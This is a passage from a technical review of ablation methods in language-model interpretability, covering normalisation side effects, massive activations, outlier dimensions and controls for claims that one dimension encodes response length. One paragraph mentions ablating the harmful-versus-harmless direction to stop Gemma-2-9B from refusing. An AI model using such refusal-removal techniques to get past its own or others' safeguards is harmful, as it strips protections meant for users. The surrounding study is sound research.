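|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The whole value, including the part shared by all prompts |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | This prompt's difference from the average |
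| Resample ablation | The value from another prompt, chosen at random | The link between the prompt and the value |
| Counterfactual ablation (a swap) | The value from a matched prompt with the opposite property | The original signal, with the opposite one in its place |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the model's prediction error lowest | The variation, with as little damage as a constant allows |
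| Scaling | $k\,x_i$ | Nothing if $k>1$, which exaggerates the value |

Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since nothing makes it a neutral state for the model. Zeroing can also do more damage because all components share one stream, so removing even an irrelevant component this way can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method for this reason, and found that preserving performance under it required keeping more components.

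The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and the two standard deviations overlap. We expect similar results from the two methods when a component's average output is small compared with how much it varies. The dimension in the invented example is the opposite case, since its average is 6.5 and it varies by only about 1.

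Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Let $a$ be the value for the prompt being edited and $a'$ the value for its matched partner. With midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a'-a$, replacing the value with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the long prompt in the example, $a = 7$ and $a' = 6$, so setting the value to 0 is a dose of $2 \times 6.5/(-1) = -13$. For the short prompt it is a dose of +13. Zeroing therefore pushes both prompts far past the short end of the model's normal range. Mean ablation is milder, but it isn't neutral for every pair. Replacing the value with the mean of 6.5 is a dose of 0 for this pair, but −7 for the long prompt in a pair with values of 6.9 and 6.8.

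Ahmad and colleagues measured how units later in the network responded to such doses. The response was close to a straight line between −1 and 1 but levelled off beyond −1, so we can't infer what the value does in normal use from the effect of an extreme edit. They tested MLP neurons and other directions defined by the weights, in a task where the model answers "true" or "false" in one token. Nobody has shown the same near-linear response for the length of a generated text.

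Mean ablation can also help show whether dimension $i$ holds the planned length of a response or only counts the tokens written so far. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* computes a separate mean for each token position. If the dimension is only a counter, its value at step 8 is about the same in every response, so replacing it with the average for step 8 changes almost nothing. Replacing it with one average over all steps would hold the count constant. A dimension that holds the planned length would lose its information either way. Comparing the two ablations would therefore be an easy follow-up to any claim based on the generation step.

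### One edit can rescale every other dimension

Zeroing a dimension is a special case of directional ablation, which removes the part of a vector $h$ that lies along a unit vector $v$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $v$ is the axis of dimension $i$, it is 1 in entry $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so $h \cdot v = h_i$. The formula then sets entry $i$ of $h$ to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged. If $v$ is spread over many dimensions, the same edit changes all of them. To set the component along $v$ to a constant $c$ instead of 0, we subtract $(h\cdot v - c)\,v$.

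Because the next block reads a normalised copy of $h'$, the edit also rescales the other entries, and the replacement value determines by how much. Take $h = (10, 1, 1, 1)$, ignore the gains, and look at one of the small entries after RMSNorm:

| First entry | RMS of the vector | Each other entry after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unedited) | 5.07 | 0.197 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0.87 | 1.155 |
| 9.5 (mean ablation) | 4.83 | 0.207 |

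Zeroing the first entry makes each of the others about 5.9 times larger. Replacing it with a mean of 9.5 makes them only 5% larger.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, give the general formula for the length of the vector after directional ablation:

$$\lVert h'\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2\,(1-\kappa^2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For a single dimension, $\kappa^2$ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies on it. RMS is proportional to length, so zeroing the dimension makes every other entry larger after normalization by a factor of $\tau = 1/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. In the example, $\kappa^2 = 100/103$ and $\tau = \sqrt{103/3} \approx 5.86$. A dimension of average size in a 4,096-dimensional model has $\kappa^2 = 1/4096$, and zeroing it makes the other entries 0.01% larger. For a 5% increase, the zeroed dimension would have to account for about 9%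 of the squared length, which requires a value roughly 20 times the typical one. The side effect therefore matters mainly for massive activations, the few entries that are far larger than the rest.

Scaling has the opposite side effect. Multiplying a dimension that holds 9% of the squared length by 10 makes the vector about 3.1 times longer, so every other dimension reaches the next block at 32% of its normal size.

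The effect can be stronger inside an attention block, because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, both computed from normalised vectors. If zeroing the dimension makes the other entries 5.86 times larger at both positions, their part of the score grows about 34-fold, unless the model normalises its queries and keys again. A head that previously spread its weight over many tokens might then put almost all of it on one.

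After the last layer, Dang and Ngo can write down the whole effect exactly. For one dimension, their result becomes

$$\mathrm{logit}'_t = \tau\left(\mathrm{logit}_t - W_{t,i}\,g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\right).$$

The bracket removes the dimension's own term from each token's score, and $\tau$ multiplies all the scores. This makes no difference if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but when the model samples, $\tau$ acts like a lower temperature. With $\kappa^2 = 0.5$, a temperature of 0.6 becomes 0.42. A lower temperature can contribute to loops, as it did in the small Qwen model, so zeroing a large dimension could lengthen responses even if the dimension held no information about length.

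Two tests can separate the two effects at a single block. In the first, we normalise before zeroing entry $i$, so the other entries keep their usual size and only the dimension's own signal is missing. In the second, we keep entry $i$ and multiply the others by $\tau$. If the second test changes response length as much as the original ablation did, rescaling is enough to explain the result.

Zeroing can also remove a component that the vectors for all text share. Dang and Ngo ablated directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the usual way to stop a model refusing. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction $v$ overlapped with a large component shared by the last-layer vectors, and half of the responses degenerated into repetition. Setting the part along $v$ to its average for harmless prompts, instead of to 0, kept the rate below 5% in every run. Dang and Ngo's own fix, removing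 the shared component from $v$ before ablating, reduced the rate to 1%. That fix can't be used to test a single dimension, because the corrected $v$ would generally no longer be an axis. Using the average can still make answers worse. On ordinary prompts, a judge model rated the edited Gemma-2-9B's answer worse than the unedited one's in 28% of comparisons and better in 4.5%.

### Controls for a claim about length

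The most important comparison is with random dimensions matched for size. Their average and spread should be similar to the candidate's, and the experiment should move them by the same absolute amount. They then cause about the same rescaling, so any extra effect of the candidate needs another explanation. If the candidate changes length more than each of 99 matched dimensions does, the p-value is 1/100, provided the researcher didn't choose the candidate on the same prompts. The largest dimensions may have no match in their layer, in which case the nearest substitute is an edit of the same size along a random direction.

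Testing several values of the dimension is better than testing one, with some inside the model's normal range and some on each side of the original value. If the dimension carries length, pushing it one way should lengthen responses and pushing it the other way should shorten them. If the intervention is only damaging the model, both pushes are more likely to change length in the same direction.

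Swaps allow a sharper test because they predict a particular result. In one of Mazaheri's experiments, a successful swap should have made the model give one specific wrong answer out of four options. A swap that only damaged the computation would still produce that answer about a quarter of the time. The unedited model almost never gives it, and using that model as the baseline had produced six false positives in an earlier run. Mazaheri therefore compared the predicted wrong answer with the other wrong answers. To test for length, we could insert values from prompts with short, medium and long responses. The length of the edited responses should follow the length of the source responses if the dimension carries length, but not if the swap only does damage.

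Evaluating an ablation requires a check for broken text. Dang and Ngo call a response degenerate if it is at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrinks it to less than a fifth of its size. This test detects loops with little computation. Automated judges are less reliable. One common classifier labelled 1.7% of a set of degenerate responses as harmful, while another labelled 98.3% of the same set that way. Multiple-choice tests can miss the problem entirely, because the model only has to rank a few letters. Edits that moved MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points changed up to 88% of free-form answers to harmless prompts.

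A fair comparison of quality has to account for the change in length, for example by comparing a 50-word answer from the edited model with one the unedited model wrote when asked for 50 words. Responses that hit the token limit should be counted separately, because their full length is unknown.

The last control is to measure unrelated behaviours, such as the response's language, tone and accuracy, and whether the model refuses. The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows the contrast to look for. When the five heads that mattered for GSM8K were removed, performance fell by 60.2% on arithmetic with zero ablation, but by only 1.0% on general tasks. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

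### A model for the design

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows how several of these controls work together, though for a direction rather than a single dimension. It studies how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct responds when a request conflicts mildly with its values, such as a request to draft an unkind message. On 42 of 100 such prompts, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering.

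Jalal-Kamali first checked whether the model's internal state predicted this choice before the response began. A linear probe reached 87% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But any model is more likely to ask questions when a prompt is ambiguous, so the probe might have detected only the prompt's ambiguity. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had not written any of the responses, and it still reached 72%. The same control would be useful for length. If a different model's activations predict answer length almost as well as the original model's do, the length probe is mostly detecting which questions call for long answers.

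The direction was the average vector at layer 40 for prompts that led to a question, minus the average for the rest. When it was added at seven strengths from −12 to +12, the share of clarifying questions rose steadily with strength, from 0% at −12 to 40% without an edit and 86% at +12. The model's text stayed fluent at both extremes.

For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The edit removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back.

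| Clarifying questions out of 50 | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Each prompt served as its own comparison. In the first test, 14 prompts stopped producing a question and 2 started ($p = 0.004$). In the second, 18 stopped and none started. The directions from the two halves were largely the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Removing the random direction still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses in the two tests, so the edit did reach the output.

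However, that control is weaker than it looks, because the edits can differ in size even though both directions have length 1. A typical vector at layer 40 has length 12.1. In 8,192 dimensions, its component along a random direction is usually only about $12.1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.13$, while its component along the fitted direction may be much larger. Changed wording doesn't prove that the edits were similar in size either, since one different token can alter everything that follows. A better control would move the vector by the same distance as the fitted edit, along many random directions.

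### When an ablation has no effect

If ablating the dimension leaves response length unchanged, the dimension may be irrelevant to length, the edit may have been too small, or later computation may have rebuilt what the edit removed.

The clearest demonstration of rebuilding comes from Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer that passes its vectors through the same 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, removed a direction tied to the concept that a prompt asked about. All 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct when they removed it only in the second pass, but 71% did when they removed it in the second, third and fourth passes. Evidently, the later passes could work out the concept again from the rest of the text.

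The number of directions removed also mattered. Removing ten directions in the second pass alone left only 6 of the 42 answers correct. Someone who had removed only the single direction in that pass would have concluded that the pass hardly mattered. Removing ten random word directions left 87–97% intact in the models tested, so the damage can't be explained by the loss of just any ten directions.

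Wang and Reid also replaced one concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they edited passes two to four, but in only 21% when they edited the second pass alone. When the second-pass edit failed, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 among all tokens by the end of that pass and fell back to 44 by the end of the last, while the original answer returned to first place. Editing only the fourth pass succeeded in 25% of trials. Rebuilding can't explain the failures there because no pass follows. By then the original answer was already in first place, and the edit was too weak to displace it.

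Ordinary transformers run each layer only once, but they can compensate too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer led another to make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found the same for individual attention heads across several model families. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This compensation varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

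Normalisation causes part of this compensation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual-stream vector, and RMSNorm or LayerNorm then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation shortened the vector on 100% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the compensation. In the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it explained at most 4.5%. The two figures are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced each unit's value with the one from a matched prompt, which need not shorten the vector.

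Ahmad and colleagues also question whether the network reacts to damage at all. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded linearly to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. These units already oppose the signal in the unedited model, and they oppose it less when it weakens. Suppose dimension $i$ raises the score of the stop token by 1.0, and a later neuron that reads the dimension lowers it by 0.7. Removing the dimension also removes the neuron's opposition, so the score falls by only 0.3. That 0.3 is the dimension's true net effect, even though the small drop looks like a repair. Testing several doses can help distinguish this from a backup that switches on only after a large loss, which would produce a bend instead of a straight line.

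Because the residual stream is a running sum, we can test directly whether later blocks rebuild a single ablated dimension. Suppose $x_i$ is 3, we set it to 0 once, and later blocks normally add 1 more. If their contributions don't change, the final value will be 1 instead of 4. If the final value is 3.5, they have restored 2.5 of the missing 3, and comparing each block's contribution with its contribution in the unedited run shows which blocks did it. Both runs need the same text for a fair comparison, because their inputs diverge once one token differs.

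If later blocks rebuild the value, we can hold $x_i$ fixed at every later layer, as Jalal-Kamali did with a direction. If response length still doesn't change, the model doesn't need this dimension to set length on these prompts, perhaps because other dimensions hold the same information. Pushing the dimension to values it rarely takes might still control length, but testing that requires a separate experiment with its own controls.

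## Large dimensions that do general work

Ablating a dimension can change response length even if the dimension has no specific role in controlling length. Some dimensions support everything the model does, so overwriting one disrupts the whole model, including when it stops generating. This general disruption is the main rival explanation for any effect of a single dimension. It is most plausible for dimensions with very large values, which researchers also notice first.

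### Size without influence

An early warning came from work on comparing word vectors. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

to which each dimension contributes one term. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these terms over random pairs of tokens in four models with 768 dimensions each. Between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the result. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension supplied 99.6% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions supplied 97%.

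They then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing them made almost no difference, while in BERT the mismatch was smaller. They zeroed the dimensions after normalisation, so the other dimensions kept their usual size. Removing the same values from the residual stream could have done more damage.

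### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed large values from the residual stream. A massive activation is the value of one dimension at one token. It must exceed 100 and be roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer.

In Llama-2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Very large values appeared only in dimensions 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, they appeared in dimensions 2,100 and 4,743, only at the first token. They emerged abruptly after layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model, then stayed nearly constant until the last few layers.

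Sun and colleagues replaced these values with either zero or their averages over 100 texts, at the layer where the values first appear. The table shows mean accuracy on five multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks, where guessing would give about 40%.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95 |
| Llama-2-7B | Zero | infinite | 36.75 |
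| Llama-2-7B | Average | 5.47 | 68.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Llama-2-13B | Average | 4.88 | 71.92 |

These values must be present for the models to work, but their variation from text to text doesn't matter. Zeroing them alone would have changed response length dramatically, along with everything else. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of median-sized values and found no loss. That control is weak, because changing 0.2 to 0 is a tiny change. Comparing the effect of zeroing the large values with that of setting them to their average gives much better evidence.

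The massive activations seem to help attention add a constant vector at every position. Once they have formed, each attention block directs most of its attention to the tokens that carry them, and those tokens contribute nearly the same vector at every position. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value to supply that constant directly. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

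Averaging over positions can also mislead when a dimension's large values are concentrated at one token. Suppose a dimension is 2,500 at the first token and close to 0 everywhere else. In a text of 100 tokens, its average is 25. Replacing its value at every position with 25 would look like an ordinary mean ablation, but it would remove 99% of the massive activation. The average also depends on the text's length, because it is 2,500 divided by the number of tokens. A search for length information in averaged vectors would therefore find that this dimension predicts length perfectly, even though its value at any single token contains no information about length.

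Earlier searches had already found two of these dimensions. Dimension 2,533 of Llama-2-7B is the one that Dewage and colleagues' weight screen flagged in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Dimension 2,100 of Llama-2-13B has the same index as the best predictor of the generation step that Moon and colleagues found in the chat version of that model, for both the No-constraint and the Length prompt. If both papers number the dimensions the same way, there is about a 0.6% chance that any of the 15 units in Moon and colleagues' lists would match one of the two massive dimensions by luck.

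Moon and colleagues edited only the generated tokens, so their edits would not have changed a massive activation at the first token. Still, the match suggests that a search for length-related dimensions can find one with a general role. With those two prompts, positive scaling of the top units also did not shorten the summaries.

### How massive activations form

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a particular feed-forward block. The activations emerge when one entry of the block's input, at a fixed index for each model, is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model). In Llama-style models, a feed-forward block multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. If one entry dominates the input, both quantities grow in proportion to it, so their product grows with its square. Mao and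 colleagues show that the block's output is then a mix of a few columns of its output matrix, and that the large entries of these columns are on the massive dimensions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also locates the origin in one layer, and attributes it to the RMSNorm and feed-forward parameters together.

A single dimension can have a very large, reproducible effect without representing anything in the text. Overwriting the gating entry at that layer should either prevent massive activations or create them at tokens that normally have none. Either change could affect response length even though the entry doesn't represent length.

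Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations or just end up with them, partly because the optimiser also favours large values on single dimensions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tested one version of the second view, that massive activations are a makeshift solution to the conflict between the residual stream's two roles as working memory and final answer. The experiment split the stream into a scratch stream, which blocks could write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which could only accumulate. By the end of training, the unembedding read only the protected stream. If the conflict caused massive activations, the protected stream should have had no outliers.

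The table shows the models with 290 million parameters, which all reached similar perplexity. The middle column compares the largest dimension with the median one. The last column is that dimension's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

| Model and stream | Largest dimension / median | First token / all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with queries and keys normalised | 6.8 | 0.13 |
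| Split, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Split, protected stream, stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier survived in the protected stream, smaller but more concentrated on the first token. The paper presents this as evidence that massive activations have a function. However, the protected stream receives copies of the scratch stream through a map that starts out as the identity. An outlier on dimension 22 of the scratch stream will therefore also appear on dimension 22 of the protected stream unless training removes it, and the outlier did appear there. Normalising the queries and keys eliminated the concentration on the first token without raising perplexity, which suggests that the model does not strictly need it. The experiment also used only one training run per design and did not ablate the outlier. It shows that large dimensions can persist after a redesign,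 but gives only weak evidence that the model needs them.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Massive activations occur at a few tokens, but other dimensions have extreme values for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied these outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and had it predict the first token of the next word. They counted a value as extreme if its absolute size was in the top 1% across all dimensions and passages, and a dimension as an outlier if its median value was extreme.

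They then set all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero together, or kept those and zeroed everything else.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, unedited (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Accuracy, only outliers kept (%) | Distinct tokens predicted, unedited | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
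| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In six of the eight models, zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy by between 4.7 and 19.2 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1%, but random dimensions mostly have ordinary values, so this control doesn't separate the outliers' role from their size. OPT-13B's four outliers are the most extreme of all, on average 29 standard deviations above the mean size, yet zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a large value alone is evidently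 not enough to make a dimension important. Rescaling can't explain the losses either, because the edited values feed directly into the unembedding, with no normalisation step in between.

The outliers favour common tokens, which is the main clue to their function. With only its outliers left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Llama-3 mostly predicted "in", a comma, an opening bracket or "and". Zeroing the outliers instead made most models predict a wider range of tokens. Always guessing common words is crude but sometimes works, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers in this dataset.

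Macocco and colleagues also split each token's logit into contributions from the outliers and from all other dimensions. When Pythia predicted a favoured token, the 36 outliers contributed about 5 to its logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. This boost hardly depended on context. When Pythia correctly predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the logit for "the", and "States" had the higher logit only because of the other dimensions. The outliers therefore act like a constant term that the other dimensions must offset when a different token is correct. Dimension 275 in the small GPT-2-scale model had a similar role.

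At step 500 of training, Pythia already overpredicted common words such as "the" and "and", though its last layer had only one outlier dimension. Outliers appeared in large numbers around steps 3,000 to 4,000, when zeroing them lowered performance by less than half a point. By the end of training, zeroing them lowered it by 8.7 points.

Three models don't fit this account. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the favoured tokens sum to almost zero. StableLM lost the most accuracy, but its outliers favoured no particular token, and zeroing them made its predictions less varied. Macocco and colleagues could not explain these cases. They also never zeroed one outlier by itself, so the results don't show how much any single dimension matters.

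The earlier paper *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that outliers in BERT and RoBERTa track how common the *input* token is. Removing them seemed to make BERT predict common tokens more often, the reverse of the later result. The findings may not conflict, because BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and the two studies defined outliers differently.

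### A possible route to response length

Macocco and colleagues measured single predictions, not generated text, so it is only a hypothesis that these dimensions affect response length. The dimensions could do so in at least two ways.

One is punctuation. The outliers strongly favour the comma in Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5. If they favour the full stop less, zeroing them would make the model end sentences sooner. Suppose a model writes 20-token sentences and has a one-in-five chance of ending its response after each one, so its responses average 100 tokens. If its sentences shrink to 15 tokens and that chance stays the same, the average falls to 75 tokens.

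The other is the token that ends the response. It occurs once per document or reply, far less often than "the" or a comma. If the outliers boost it less than they boost common words, zeroing them would raise its relative probability and shorten responses. But fine-tuning for chat may have changed the token's weights on these dimensions, in which case responses could get longer.

To test this, we could run the edited and unedited models on the same text and, at every step, take the probabilities of punctuation and the end token from the unedited model. The edited model would choose only among the other tokens. If response length returned to normal, the edit must have affected length through those few tokens. We could then check whether the outliers' contribution to those tokens differs before short and long responses. If it doesn't, the dimensions give the model a constant push towards or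 away from stopping and hold no information about length.

### Large dimensions can carry information

Large dimensions can also encode something specific. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. In each fine-tuned model, they took the dimension with the highest variance and classified sentences by whether its value was above or below a threshold chosen on training data. The table compares this method with the full model on new data, with results averaged over the five tasks and four training runs.

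| Model | Full model (%) | One dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 |

The most striking result is from GPT-2, where one dimension reached 91.69% accuracy on film reviews, against 91.77% for the full model. Rudman and colleagues also count Pythia-410M as a success, but its single dimension lost no accuracy on one task and did worse than guessing on another.

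This is good evidence that an outlier can hold specific information after fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence for an anchor, because the experiment measured the dimension but never changed it. Fine-tuning on a two-way decision also trains the model to separate the two classes, which may spread the label across many dimensions. In BERT, for instance, the largest outlier performed poorly on a question-answering task, while the fifth-largest did only 0.56% worse than the full model. GPT-2's top three outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning on every task. A dimension that separates good reviews from bad ones after one training run, and paraphrases from non-paraphrases after another, looks more like general-purpose capacity than an anchor for either distinction.

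Work on sparse autoencoders gives a second reason not to dismiss dimensions that are always active. Most directions that an autoencoder learns are active on few tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on more than 10%. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense latents reflect something in the model itself and are not artefacts of training the autoencoder, as researchers had suspected. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the vectors of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense latents, although dense latents did reappear when an equal number of ordinary directions was removed instead.

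Some dense latents have functions that could plausibly affect the vector's length. One group tracks the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Another is related to how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Removing one pair from this second group made the predictions more concentrated, as a lower temperature would. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed, so it depended largely on the vector's length. The result shows that a signal can be present almost everywhere and still have an identifiable function. However, the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, all of which are directions, not single dimensions.

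Large dimensions may also make a real anchor harder to detect. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes for grammatical features, such as past tense, on 25 models. In some model families, a few dimensions accounted for nearly all the variance in the middle layers, with values of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Probes still worked in those layers, but adding a vector to change the grammatical feature was less effective than in other layers. The link between large dimensions and weaker edits is only a correlation, and they judged the edits with a probe, not by the text the model wrote. Still, a failed edit in such a layer is weak evidence that a dimension doesn't matter.

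### Telling a general dimension from an anchor

The swaps between short- and long-answer prompts described earlier are one way to tell a general dimension from an anchor, and two other tests should distinguish them too.

| Test | General dimension | Anchor for length |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each value with the average for its token position | Length and accuracy barely change | Short and long responses become more alike in length |
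| Zero the dimension and predict ordinary text | Accuracy falls on many kinds of token | Accuracy falls mainly where the text could end |

The first row applies only if the general dimension is almost constant, as massive activations are. GPT-2's outliers vary a great deal, and replacing them with an average could do real damage. The side effects then matter most, and we can compare them with those of editing a dimension whose general role is known. In Llama-2-7B, we could shrink the massive activations in dimension 2,533 just enough to shift the average response length by 20%, then adjust the edit to the candidate until it shifts the length by the same amount. If editing the candidate reduces accuracy on ordinary text as much as editing dimension 2,533 does, general disturbance is enough to explain the candidate's effect on length. An anchor should change length with a much smaller loss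 of accuracy.

A dimension can also have a large constant part that the whole model relies on and a small variation that carries length. Swapping its value between matched prompts suits this case too, because the prompts share the constant part and differ only in the variation.

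## Testing a dimension against other directions

A dimension can predict response length, and even change it when we edit it, even when the model represents length along a direction spread over thousands of dimensions. The dimension may only be the largest component of that direction. To find out, we need to compare it with random directions, a direction fitted to length, and the best axis of a randomly rotated basis.

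### How much of a random direction one dimension holds

The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so a typical entry in 4,096 dimensions has a magnitude of 1/64, or about 0.016. The entries of a random direction behave like Gaussian draws with that standard deviation, and the largest of 4,096 is usually about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, or 0.059. The largest entry therefore accounts for about 0.35% of the squared length, and for more than 0.5% in only about one random direction in 40. The ten largest entries account for 2.7%, the 100 largest for 17%, and it takes about 500 to reach half.

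Each entry is also the cosine of the angle between the direction and that dimension's axis. The entry of 0.3 in the earlier probe example is five times the usual maximum for a random direction, but the probe direction still lies 73 degrees from the axis. A direction lies within 45 degrees of the axis only if its entry exceeds 0.71.

Even a modest lean of this kind can make a dimension look impressive. Suppose that length lies along a unit vector $u$, that every direction has the same amount of independent noise, and that $u \cdot x$ predicts length with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The signal along $u$ then has nine times the variance of the noise. Dimension $i$ receives a fraction $u_i^2$ of the signal's variance and the full noise, so its own score is

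$$R_i^2 = \frac{9u_i^2}{9u_i^2+1}.$$

| Largest entry of $u$ | Share of squared length | $R^2$ of that dimension alone | $R^2$ of all the other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 (typical random direction) | 0.35% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 (length lies on the axis) | 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The second row is concerning because deleting this dimension lowers the total score by only 0.01, even though its $R^2$ of 0.45 is higher than the 0.38 that Moon and colleagues found for their best unit in the original model. Donnelly and Roegiest found much the same result when they deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs.

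### Running the comparison

The simplest check is to fit a probe to length and look at its largest entry, but raw probe weights understate the influence of outlier dimensions. Multiplying each weight by its dimension's standard deviation before calculating shares corrects for this. The 0.35% baseline assumes a uniformly random direction, but if the dimensions are correlated, even a probe fitted to noise may not point in a uniformly random direction. Fitting the same probe to shuffled lengths gives a fairer baseline.

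The rotation test compares whole searches:

1. Standardise every dimension to a variance of 1.
2. Choose the dimension that best predicts length on half of the prompts, and score it on the other half.
3. Multiply all the vectors by a random rotation matrix, so that every new dimension is a random direction in the old basis, and repeat step 2.
4. Do this for 99 rotations. If the original winner beats all 99 rotated winners, the p-value is 1/100.

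Without step 1, the original axes could outperform rotated ones simply because they keep a high-variance outlier separate, regardless of how they represent length. Suppose 4,095 dimensions have a variance of 1 and one outlier has a variance of 4,096. A rotation mixes the outlier into every new dimension, so their average variance is about 2. If the outlier is unrelated to length, the rotated dimensions contain about twice as much noise as the ordinary ones did.

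If the candidate predicts length no better than the rotated winners, we have no reason to single out its axis. If it beats them but a fitted direction predicts much better on new prompts, the length direction is only partly aligned with the axis. For length to lie on the axis, the candidate should predict as well as the fitted direction, and the remaining dimensions should predict length poorly. This last condition is strict, because a model could also store a second copy of the information in other dimensions.

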